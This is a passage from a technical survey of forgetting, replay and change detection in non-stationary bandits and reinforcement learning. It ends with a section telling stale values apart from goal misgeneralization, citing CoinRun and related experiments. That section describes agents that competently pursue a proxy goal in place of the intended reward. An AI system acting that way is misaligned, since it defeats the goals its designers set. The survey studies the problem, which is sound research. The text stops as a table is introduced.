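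up ← max(0, up + x − m − ε)

down ← max(0, down + m − x − ε)

While an option's average payoff stays the same, the allowance ε tends to shrink both totals towards zero. If either total reaches a threshold h, the algorithm discards that option's data. For example, if the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2, with ε at 0.1 and h at 5, each new payoff adds 0.5 on average to the "down" total, which reaches h after about ten tries.

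M-UCB, which Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, uses an even simpler test. For K options, it has three settings: a window w, an alarm threshold b and a share e of rounds for forced exploration. In each round it does the following:

1. It checks its place in a repeating cycle of K/e rounds. In K of these rounds it tries each option once, however poor the option looks.
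2. In all other rounds it chooses the option with the highest UCB, using only data since the last restart.
3. It records the payoff.
4. If it now has at least w payoffs from that option, it adds up the latest w/2 and the w/2 before them.
5. If the two sums differ by more than b, it discards the data on every option and restarts.

Suppose option A has a mean reward of 0.8 and option B has 0.3, with w = 200 and e = 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the recommended threshold b is about 44.5. If A's mean reward falls to 0.2, each new reward from A widens the difference between the two sums by 0.6 on average, so the alarm comes after 75 tries of A. The learner chooses A in 19 rounds out of 20, so those tries take about 79 rounds.

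If B rises to 0.9 instead, the change is just as large and the test again needs 75 payoffs, this time from B. But the learner tries B only once every 20 rounds, so detection takes about 1,500 rounds. Without forced exploration it could take far longer, because the test can only detect the improvement from payoffs the learner gets by trying B, and UCB tries B less and less often.

The generalized likelihood ratio test makes better use of each payoff. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) used it in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*. It tries every way of splitting an option's n payoffs into an earlier group of s and a later group of n − s, and computes

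s × kl(earlier average, overall average) + (n − s) × kl(later average, overall average)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how badly an average of y fits data with an average of x. If the largest result exceeds ln(n^(3/2)/δ), the algorithm restarts. The setting δ controls the risk of a false alarm.

If B has 100 payoffs averaging 0.3 before its mean rises to 0.9, and δ is 0.01, this test needs about 18 new payoffs, or 360 rounds at the same rate of exploration. Its advantage over M-UCB here comes partly from a less strict alarm threshold. Unlike CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, it doesn't require the designer to guess the smallest change worth detecting. Checking every split takes a lot of computation, but Besson and colleagues found that checking only some hardly affected regret.

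### The cost of forced exploration

More forced exploration shortens the delay but wastes more rounds. Suppose the test needs n payoffs from an option and no round can lose more than 1. Forced exploration then costs at most eT over the run. Each change can go undetected for about nK/e rounds, so the total loss from these two sources is at most about

eT + CnK/e

The best share is e = √(CnK/T), which makes the total 2√(CnKT). If the run is 100 times as long, the learner should explore a tenth as often, and the limit on its loss rises tenfold. This is the same √T growth as in the lower bound. The formula leaves out the ordinary loss from learning and the loss from false alarms, which Cao and colleagues include in their full proof.

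In practice, this can be too much exploration. Besson and colleagues generated thousands of random problems with 20,000 rounds, five options and up to six changes. Every method below used klUCB, a more precise form of UCB, as its basic learner. The table gives average regret for three amounts of forced exploration.

| Method | Standard amount | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| klUCB, no forgetting | 515 | 515 | 515 |
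| Sliding window | 826 | 826 | 826 |
| Likelihood ratio test | 611 | 404 | 252 |
| CUSUM | 973 | 640 | 347 |
| M-UCB's test | 1,070 | 716 | 415 |

At the standard exploration setting, the learner that never forgot beat every method designed for change, partly because the best option stayed the same in some of the problems. With a tenth as much exploration, learners using any of the three change-detection tests did better than the learner without a test, and they restarted nearly as often as before.

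Forgetting matters more when the best option does change. In another of the team's problems, one of three options changed at each of four points over 100,000 rounds. Plain klUCB had a regret of 4,769, compared with 1,420 for the likelihood ratio test and 1,269 for a sliding window whose designer knew the number of changes. A learner given the exact restart times had a regret of only 114, so over 90 per cent of the likelihood ratio test's regret came from having to find the changes.

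The same experiments suggest that changes are harder to detect when they affect only one option. In the problem with four such changes over 20,000 rounds, the likelihood ratio method restarted 2.1 times on average. In a problem where all three options changed each time, it restarted four times, even though some of the changes were smaller.

Forced exploration is unnecessary if changes always show up in the option that the learner is using. Besson and colleagues cite work by Mukherjee and Maillard on options that all change together, and by Seznec and colleagues on options that can only get worse. In such cases, regret can grow with ln T instead of √T. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) applies the same idea to automatic controllers, which can detect certain changes from the outputs they observe during normal operation.

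An algorithm with change detection can outperform others without detecting any changes. Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click rates for six Yahoo news articles and reported 50 to 60 per cent less regret than five other methods. M-UCB raises an alarm when the number of clicks differs enough between the two halves of a window. Their window held 800 payoffs, for which their formula gives a threshold of about 108 clicks. Every change in the click rates was smaller than 0.1, which shifts the difference between the halves by less than 40 clicks. The alarm therefore almost certainly never went off, and M-UCB's advantage probably came from its ordinary UCB rule.

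Liu and colleagues found that CUSUM-UCB did better than sliding windows and discounting on similar Yahoo data, but Besson and colleagues later found mistakes in the proof of its regret bound.

### When the number of changes is unknown

Most of these settings depend on C, which a designer rarely knows. Auer, Gajane and Ortner solved this problem in 2019 with the AdSwitch algorithm. As Besson and colleagues describe it, AdSwitch uses the number of changes it has detected so far in place of C. It drops options that look poor but rechecks them at random. For each check, it picks a possible size of change, Δ, and tries the option about 1/Δ² times in a row. Ignoring constants, it makes four tries to look for a change of 0.5 and 100 for a change of 0.1. It checks for large changes more often because those checks need fewer tries.

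AdSwitch's regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, but it performed poorly in Besson and colleagues' simulations. In a run of 5,000 rounds, its regret was 1,339, compared with 199 for the likelihood ratio method and 270 for klUCB without forgetting. It was also too slow to test on longer runs.

A learner can also save exploration by ignoring changes that hardly matter. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, treat an option as unsafe once its total loss over some stretch of rounds, compared with the best option in each round, reaches

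√(K × length of the stretch)

When there are two options, an option that is 0.1 worse than the other becomes unsafe after 200 rounds, and an option that is 0.5 worse becomes unsafe after eight. A significant shift occurs only when every option has become unsafe since the last significant shift. If the best option loses its lead for a few rounds and then regains it, the learner does not need to restart.

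The META algorithm retries dropped options at random times, running short trials more often than long ones. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of significant shifts, which may be much smaller than C. META also achieves the V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate for gradual drift, without knowing V. Both rates omit logarithmic factors.

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presented MASTER, a prominent method for making almost any ordinary learner adapt to an unknown number of changes with the best possible regret. *DARLING* (2026) identifies an error in the proof and describes an easy fix as unlikely.

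### Results from 2026

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, add that MASTER's alarm thresholds are too high to detect changes in runs of practical length. Their method, DAL, combines any ordinary bandit learner with a change detector and forced exploration. It doesn't require the number or size of the changes as input, but its regret guarantee holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

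DAL can explore less when options are related. Suppose each of 100 options has ten known features, and its average payoff is a weighted sum of them. Any change in the weights then changes the average payoff of at least one of ten suitably chosen options, so the learner can monitor those ten instead of all 100.

In tests of 50,000 rounds, with about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes on average, DAL had lower regret than the competing methods. Its lead shrank as changes became more frequent, because it missed more of them. When rewards drifted randomly but slowly, DAL also did better than a method that gives recent data more weight. At the slowest drift tested, the weighting method's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of problem and 3.4 times DAL's in another. With faster drift, the weighting method did better than DAL in two of the three types of problem.

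These tests provide little evidence about how well the learner detects an improvement in a single unused option. Most of the abrupt changes altered many options at once, so the learner could often detect them from the option it was already using. The published formula also requires very little forced exploration. With ten monitored options and 50,000 rounds, the learner tries each option once at the start and would not repeat the cycle for about 165,000 rounds unless it restarted. In problems with a limited set of options, the tested version also ran its detector on the learner's ordinary choices, which must have supplied most of the data.

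Other recent work varies exploration over time or tries to avoid losing reward to exploration in stable periods. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) gradually reduces exploration after each restart and increases it again after an alarm. Its exploration setting doesn't depend on the number of changes. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) shows that one algorithm can achieve the best regret rates against both a single fixed option and a changing best option, but only for payoffs without random noise.

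## Forgetting, replay and change detection in agents that act over many steps

Forgetting and change detection are harder in a maze than in a bandit problem for two reasons. A bandit learner can check any option with a single choice, while an agent in a maze may first have to make a long series of moves that each look like a mistake according to its stored values. A change in one square also alters the values of all the squares that lead to it.

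### Sutton's blocking and shortcut mazes

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton tested Dyna agents in two mazes, one where the short path closed and one where a new shortcut opened. Each agent made ten imagined updates for every real step, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Dyna-Q took about 800 steps to find the longer path after the short one closed, and it missed the new shortcut in the other maze. Dyna-AHC, which stored its policy separately from its values, collected almost no further reward in the 2,000 steps after the short path closed.

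In the blocking maze, Dyna-Q's stale model was too optimistic, so planning sent the agent to the barrier, where it discovered the error. In the shortcut maze, the stale model was too pessimistic, so planning kept the agent away from the only place where it could have discovered the error.

Random exploration rarely helps in such a maze. Suppose the shortcut lies five moves off the usual route, and each square offers four moves. With ε = 0.1, the agent makes one particular unpromising move with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, so it makes all five in a row about once in 100 million attempts. In the two-corridor maze, a single random choice at S was enough, because the one-way doors left the agent no further choices.

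### A bonus for actions not tried lately

Dyna-Q+ adds an exploration bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried an action:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × (R + κ√n + γ × max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A))

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last actually took action A in state S, and κ (kappa) is a small constant. Planning carries these bonuses back from square to square like ordinary rewards, so an untested action can attract the agent from far away. Dyna-Q+ can also simulate actions the agent has never tried, which it models as giving no reward and leaving the agent in place.

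In the two-corridor maze, going right from S leads through four moves that the agent hasn't made lately. If planning keeps all values up to date, their bonuses add about

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) × κ√n = 3.44κ√n

to the stored value of 1.458. With κ at 0.05, it takes about 100 steps for going right to look better than going left, so the agent goes right on one run in 26. If the right exit's reward has risen from 2 to 10, a single visit is enough, because planning then corrects the value at S. If nothing has changed, the visit costs the agent 2. This averages 0.08 per run, or about 2 per cent of its reward.

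In Sutton's shortcut maze, only Dyna-Q+ found the new path. It had also learned the original route faster than the other agents. But before the shortcut opened, it earned reward slightly more slowly than Dyna-Q because it kept leaving the best route to test other moves. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually fall behind Dyna-Q.

The bonus in Dyna-Q+ doesn't help with every change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reran the blocking maze with 50 imagined updates per step. Dyna-Q reached the goal 42.2 times on average before the path closed and 9.8 times afterwards, compared with 37.4 and 9.6 for Dyna-Q+. With the bonus, the agent earned about five fewer rewards before the change, though results varied by about that much between runs, and it did no better afterwards. The agent discovers a blocked path even without the bonus, so the bonus had little to improve.

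The bonus also keeps growing, so the agent will eventually test even a wall that has stood for a million steps. A maze of 47 squares with four moves each has only 188 actions to check, but a robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so it can't just count the steps since it last tried an action there. Sutton suggested that a second learning process could adjust κ to how often the environment changes.

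Some newer agents show the same asymmetry. The DreamerV2 agent adapted fully when safe lava became harmful, but kept to its long route when harmful lava became safe. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* compared it with PPO, a widely used model-free method, and with an agent that learned its model as a set of explicit rules. Both of those agents found the shortcut across the safe lava, though PPO adapted to harmful lava more slowly than the other two. In a separate comparison of exploration methods, some found a shortcut of this kind and others didn't.

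### Letting unvisited values fade

An agent without a model can let old values fade instead of adding a bonus. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, repeatedly pick random states, whether or not the agent has been there lately, and move their stored values towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × b

The forgetting rate η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary updates correct the values again in places the agent still visits, while values elsewhere drift to b.

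A baseline of 0 helps when the agent overestimates places it no longer visits. It makes the error worse for the improved right corridor, because the stored value of 1.458 decays towards 0 when the correct value is 7.29. A high baseline raises the stored value instead. With b at 10 and η at 0.01, the value of going right passes 2.916 after 19 forgetting updates, and the agent tries that corridor. Störck and colleagues found that a high baseline encourages exploration, though they tested this only briefly.

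They also proved an upper limit on the error of a value that gets no ordinary updates. This limit is lowest with complete forgetting if the old value could be further from the truth than the baseline, and with no forgetting if the baseline could be further. Agents rarely know which case applies, so the method uses gradual forgetting as a compromise.

In all six tests with changing environments, agents with fading values did better than the same agents without fading. But PPO had the highest average reward in three of the six. PPO learns only from recent experience gathered under its current policy, so it has no outdated records to replay. However, it did not learn one of the tasks at all, and its reward on another dropped sharply.

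Fading requires a way to generate possible states. A designer usually knows which joint angles a robot arm can reach, but can't easily generate realistic camera images at random.

### What theory adds for sequences of actions

Theorists usually score these agents by dynamic regret, the expected reward they lose compared with the best policy for each episode. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* reports that methods with a fixed window, discount rate or restart schedule had regret bounds of L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) at best, where T is the number of episodes and L is roughly the number of changes. Its own method, MASTER, was meant to achieve √(LT). For ten changes in a million episodes, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 21,500 and 3,200. MASTER schedules several copies of a learner for periods of different lengths and always follows the one with the shortest period.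 The short periods are meant to catch large changes quickly, and the long ones to catch small changes. MASTER restarts if the rewards don't fit what a stable environment would produce.

MASTER has not worked well in practice. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that its alarms can't go off in runs of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, so in shorter runs it behaves much like a learner that restarts at random. *DARLING*, which disputes the proof of MASTER's regret bound, calculates that an agent with a table of values would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes. Its own method regularly runs probing episodes, in which the agent moves at random and uses the results only to test for changes. It tests every action in every state at every step of an episode. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, this requires 8,000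 records of rewards and 800,000 records of where actions lead.

Random probing also has to reach the place that changed. If a room lies behind ten left-or-right turns, random actions reach it in about one episode in 1,024. *DARLING*'s regret guarantee therefore assumes that the agent can reach every state often enough. It also assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect. Apart from logarithmic factors, *DARLING*'s regret then grows at the best possible rate, √(SAH³NT), for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes, so even the best method loses more reward as the environment gets larger.

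An agent that has found a change still has to work out its consequences. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) point out in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that a change to one action can alter the best choice in almost all other states. When the change only adds a new action to a state, they found a fast way to keep the agent's value estimate approximately right. The computation needed depends on the episode length and the required accuracy, not on the number of states.

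### Detecting changes from prediction errors

An agent that learns from images cannot test every action separately. It can instead use a world model to detect changes, because the model's predictions get worse when the environment stops behaving as it did in training.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used this signal with DreamerV2. At each step, the model forms an internal description of the situation from the current image and its memory of the episode. Their test measures how far this description is from the ones the model would form with less information. It treats the situation as normal as long as

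D(memory alone) ≤ D(neither) − D(image alone)

where each D is the difference from the full description (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions). Suppose the differences are 1 for memory alone, 4 for the image alone and 9 for neither. Then 1 is less than 9 − 4 = 5, and there is no alarm. If lava suddenly appears where the model predicted floor, the difference for memory alone might jump to 7, which sets off the alarm.

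Designers don't have to choose a threshold for this test, so they don't need to guess how large a change will be. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried it in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, with 300 episodes in each altered environment. They didn't retrain the agent after the change, so the tests measure detection but not recovery. The agent encountered the change in every episode, so the tests also don't cover changes that an agent never encounters. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that an agent may not encounter a change immediately.

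In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach describe a system that uses DreamerV3 to predict observations and rewards 15 steps ahead. If either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the system starts retraining the model and the policy, using only data collected after that point.

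A simulated walking figure with one weakened joint recovered in fewer than 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. A simulated four-legged robot with slower motors in one leg walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps on average, though at least one run never recovered. The researchers also moved a model car from simulation to a real track. It drove more steadily after 10,000 steps, about eight minutes, but took around 40,000 to finish adapting. When they then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, it adapted in about 10,000 more steps.

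Domberg and Schildbach conclude that adaptation time is proportional to the size of the change. The car results are consistent with larger changes taking longer, but two changes to one car can't establish proportionality. The test with socks also revealed a weakness in the detector. Reward fell by about 20 per cent, but the average error in predicted observations barely changed, because only the prediction of how fast the car was turning had become much worse.

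### Discarding old replay after an alarm

Retraining on new data alone is only one possible response to an alarm. Yang compared it with two others in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, using a simulated walking figure and DreamerV3. His detector applies CUSUM, the running total of deviations used in bandit problems, to the world model's own error in predicting how the situation will develop:

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

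Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest error exceeds the recent average, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. An error three standard deviations above average adds 2.5 to S, so four in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. The detector checks one error every 100 frames, so this would take about 400 frames.

The recent average covers 100 earlier errors and moves with them. A fixed average could cause false alarms, because the model's error also changes while the agent is still learning. But a motor that wears out slowly could shift the moving average too, and the detector might never react.

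After an alarm, the agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000. It keeps its policy and everything the model has learned, and continues training. Yang compared this with keeping all the old data and with replacing the part of the model that predicts movement. The table gives average returns over three runs after he doubled gravity or halved the motors' gain (how strongly they respond to commands).

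| Change | Frames after it | Keep all data | Replace part of model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor gain halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept its old data never recovered. Discarding old data and replacing part of the model worked about equally well in the end, but the agent with the replaced part did much worse at first because it had to relearn how its body moved.

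In these runs, Yang started each response at the exact moment of the change. He also ran the full system with doubled gravity. In all three runs, the detector caught the change 200 to 1,000 frames after it happened, with no earlier false alarms, and the agent recovered just as well. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they provide less evidence than three separately trained agents would.

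When gravity increased by only 50%, discarding old data hurt performance because much of that data was still useful. The agent that kept all its data returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. A system that discards data after every alarm would therefore do worse after mild changes than one with no detector.

### When old data is worth keeping

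Yang, Thompson and Konidaris studied this choice in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a simple estimation problem. An agent has N records of some quantity, such as a motor's response to a command, and can use either all of them or only the latest w. Using only the latest w reduces the expected squared error by

(ρ² − ρ_w²) × M² − σ² × (1/w − 1/N)

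M is the size of the change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each record, ρ is the share of all records that are outdated, and ρ_w is the share of the latest w records that are outdated. The left-hand part is the benefit of removing outdated records, and the right-hand part is the extra error from averaging over fewer records.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 records, 800 of them from before the change, and σ is 1. If the response has changed by 0.5, using all the records gives an expected squared error of 0.161, compared with 0.01 for using only the latest 100, which all come from after the change, so forgetting helps a lot. If the response has changed by only 0.05, the errors are 0.0026 and 0.01, so forgetting makes the estimate worse. The two errors are equal when the change is about 0.12.

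Suppose the motor keeps switching between two states, so that half of all the records and half of the latest 100 are outdated. The benefit is then zero, however large the change, but the drawback remains.

The team tested these predictions on DreamerV3 with the same walking figure. One version of the agent learned from its full buffer, another from the latest 10,000 records, and a third from a buffer designed to keep a varied selection of past experience. The table shows each version's average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, across five runs.

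| Change | Full buffer | Latest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor gain halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Gain halved and restored repeatedly | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent data helped after large permanent changes, but hurt performance when the old conditions kept returning or when nothing changed. The varied selection did at least as well as the better of the other two in all three tests with a change, but it hurt performance when conditions stayed the same.

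A buffer of 10,000 records drawn at random from the agent's whole history did worse than the full buffer in both tests, so the benefit after a permanent change came from having recent records rather than fewer records. Emptying the buffer once, when the change happened, worked even better than always using the latest 10,000 records, with a return of 425 against 288. The agent that always used recent records was already doing worse before the change.

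The size of the change mattered too. Using recent data lowered the return by 154 when motor gain fell by 40 per cent, but raised it by 68 when gain fell by 50 per cent. The simple formula would probably favour forgetting much sooner, because a simulated body produces little random noise. Old data must therefore have benefits that the formula leaves out. One could be that it covers a wider range of positions, which a neural network needs to make good predictions.

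Results also varied with the learning method. With TD-MPC2, using only recent data made almost no difference after one motor failed (a gain of 8, with a standard error of 15). TD-MPC2 with its full buffer still had a return of nearly 800 after the failure, compared with 232 for DreamerV3, so it had much less to recover. But when the change kept reversing, using only recent data lowered TD-MPC2's return by 123. Across the team's tests, forgetting hurt more consistently under recurring changes than it helped after permanent ones.

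A robot would have to choose a buffer without being told what had changed. The team built a program that estimates the size of a change from the robot's movements, and estimates how well a record's age predicts whether it is outdated. The program detected the halved motor gain within one episode in all five runs, but chose the better buffer in only three. It chose wrongly in the other two because it underestimated how well age separated outdated records from current ones and, in one of those runs, also underestimated the size of the change.

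The program chose correctly between keeping and forgetting the old data in 19 of 24 recorded histories. Always keeping the data would probably have done about as well, since forgetting was clearly better only in the five runs where the gain was permanently halved. The program also had each complete history when it chose, whereas a working robot would have to decide soon after the change, before it could know whether the old conditions would return.

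*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off between remembering and forgetting as separate from the one between exploration and exploitation. An agent can explore enough to find every change and still choose badly between its old and new data.

### Changes in reward

Most of these tests change how the environment behaves but leave the rewards alone. Yang's and Zollicoffer's detectors likewise check only whether the model correctly predicts what the agent observes. If the reward at T1 in the Local Change Adaptation test fell from 4 to 1 and everything looked the same, neither would be likely to detect the change. Domberg and Schildbach's system also tracks errors in predicted reward, so it might detect such a change, but they haven't tested it on one.

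A change in reward also calls for a different kind of forgetting than a motor failure does. A motor failure can make an old record wrong about where an action leads, but a change in reward makes it wrong only about the reward, so discarding the whole record loses correct information. The local forgetting buffer for PlaNet and DreamerV2 avoided this loss by letting the agents keep learning movement from steps whose rewards they no longer used.

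Störck and colleagues tested changes in reward in three of their six environments. In two versions of a lunar lander game, the reward switched between two landing pads, and in a grid world, the rewards for picking up two boxes changed sign. In all three, agents with fading values did better than the same agents without fading. But in both lander games, fading values did about as well as two general methods, one that regularly resets the network and one that keeps its weights near their starting values. PPO never learned the box task. In all three environments, the switch makes the agent's usual choice worse, so the agent can detect the change by continuing to act as before. The experiments don't test whether the agent would notice if only the other pad or box became more valuable.

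## Telling a stale value from a misgeneralized goal

When the reward at the left exit of the two-corridor maze fell from 4 to 1, the agent still walked there without a wrong turn. An observer who saw only the walk could not tell why, because at least five faults can produce it:

- The agent has a stale value, which was right before the change and which no update has corrected.
- The agent plans each move afresh, but with a stale model.
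- The agent learned the wrong goal in training. It pursues something that used to go together with the reward, such as a place or a colour, and the two have now come apart.
- The agent can't observe the change, because everything it sees and receives is the same as before.
- The designers have switched off learning, so nothing that happens to the agent can alter its network.

Each fault needs a different repair. A few visits with feedback can correct a stale value, but even many more visits won't help if the network no longer learns. More practice in the old training levels would not correct a wrong goal, since the agent already scores well there.

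### Defining goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent trained on a reward R and then placed in a changed environment. Its goal has misgeneralized if it now earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to pursue some other reward. To make "appears to pursue" exact, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes:

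p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) × p(R)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) × p(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals and measures how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing one of them. The second runs over "devices", which are fixed rules for acting that have no goal. The terms p(R) and p(d) are the prior probabilities of each goal and device. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward is low and the agent explanation fits its paths better on average than the device explanation.

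In a test of this method on paths in a small grid, the agent explanation was about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation for a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be. The device explanation fitted better for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point. That policy also failed, but because it lacked the skill to navigate from there.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A system is capable of the task if designers could tune it to do the task quickly compared with training a system from scratch.

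Both definitions describe behaviour, so an agent with stale values can appear to meet them. It walks capably to the left exit, earns little, and seems to be maximising the old reward. Its history distinguishes it from a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the reward rule stays the same and the agent never learned to pursue what that rule rewards.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, worth 10, for touching a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the agent can't memorise them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end.

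An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava better, not from any attraction to the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test.

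The researchers also examined the agent's policy network (the actor) and its value network (the critic). Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and neither had learned about the coin.

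### Was the value ever right?

The most direct way to identify a stale value is to check it against the old environment. The maze agent's value of 2.916 for going left from S was exactly right when the left exit gave a reward of 4.

In CoinRun, whether a high value at the end wall is stale or misgeneralized depends on the state. The high value was correct throughout training when there was a coin beside the wall, but it was never correct for a wall without a coin, because no training level contained one. The reward rule hasn't changed either, since a coin still gives a reward of 10 wherever it lies.

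The same event can be a change of reward for one agent and a new situation for another, depending on what each observes, so it can cause either a stale value or a misgeneralized goal. Suppose a coin lies at the left exit of the two-corridor maze during training, and someone later moves it to the right exit. An agent with one table entry per room can't see the coin from S. For this agent, the left exit no longer gives a reward, and its value for going left is stale. An agent that can see the coin from S has separate entries for "coin on the left" and "coin on the right". The first is still correct and the second is blank, so nothing in its table is stale. A neural network has no blank entries, so it produces some value for the new situation by extending what it learned from the old one. If that value still favours going left, the network's goal has misgeneralized.

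### Why later correction doesn't settle it

An agent with a stale value can recover if it is allowed to continue, as the maze agent did after four bad runs. An agent with a misgeneralized goal can also recover, so recovery alone doesn't show which problem the agent had.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a grid where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent kept learning throughout. At first it was so clumsy that chopping more always increased its reward, so it learned to chop fast. It then cleared nearly all the trees, got almost no reward for a long time, and finally learned to leave trees alone when few remained. The rules for reward and regrowth never changed, so its early preference for fast chopping was wrong rather than outdated. In a version where cleared land never recovered, the agent cut down every tree and could get no more reward.

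Neither fast nor slow recovery shows whether a system had a stale value or a misgeneralized goal. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, designers could quickly retrain a system with a misgeneralized goal to do the right task. Failure to recover is also ambiguous. DreamerV2 kept choosing the worse target in Reacher even after long retraining, probably in part because its replay buffer still held old samples.

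The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test checks whether an agent can correct its behavior after experiencing only the area near a change. Failing it doesn't reveal what the agent learned to pursue. For example, a CoinRun agent might train on only the last few steps of levels that have no coin at the end wall. It could correct its values for those steps and still run to the right when placed at the start of a level.

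If an agent plans using a model of its environment, correcting that model can give another clue to the fault. If the problem is an outdated model, the correction should raise the agent's reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model could make matters worse if the agent's learned idea of reward is biased, because the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

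### Separating the features before any change

A sharper test takes place before the reward or the environment changes. The experimenter puts the trained agent in situations where features that always appeared together in training are separated, and observes which one the agent follows. No value can be stale yet, so a wrong preference must come from training.

The experimenter also has to rule out incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by testing agents on two kinds of level. In non-distinguishing levels, the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for the same behaviour, so a capable agent should do well. In distinguishing levels, the two goals conflict. An agent has misgeneralized if it does well on non-distinguishing levels but, on distinguishing levels, scores badly on the intended goal and well on the substitute.

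In one such test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had mainly learned to seek the colour. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that standard.

Brown and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, 96 of them first on one goal and then on another. They then had every agent choose between two objects, in 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, unlike in the test with the yellow gem, so experimenters can't assume which feature an agent will follow.

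An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds after the second stage. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. In this version, each feature's value starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to about 1.43.

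| Feature or object | After training on a blue diamond | After further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Diamond | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Red | 0 | 0.36 |
| Blue diamond | 1.43 | 1.79 |
| Red diamond | 0.72 | 1.43 |

The red diamond starts the second stage with half the value it needs because the agent already values diamonds, so training adds little value to red and removes none from blue. In this model, an agent choosing between the two objects picks the old goal 59 per cent of the time.

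The surviving preference for the blue diamond works much like a stale value. It was right in the first stage, and the agent never saw in the second stage that a blue diamond no longer earned a reward. In the model, training lowers the old goal's value if it appears in the second stage as an unrewarded object. The same agent can also prefer diamonds of every colour, but that is a different fault, because the first stage rewarded only the blue one.

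This kind of test finds only the confusions the experimenter thinks of. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent ignored it, but experimenters needed a permeable wall to show that the actor was moving right rather than looking for a wall.

### Three hard cases

The table applies the questions to the LoCA agent that trains near T1 after the reward there drops, to CoinRun with the coin moved, and to a policy that designers freeze before redefining its reward.

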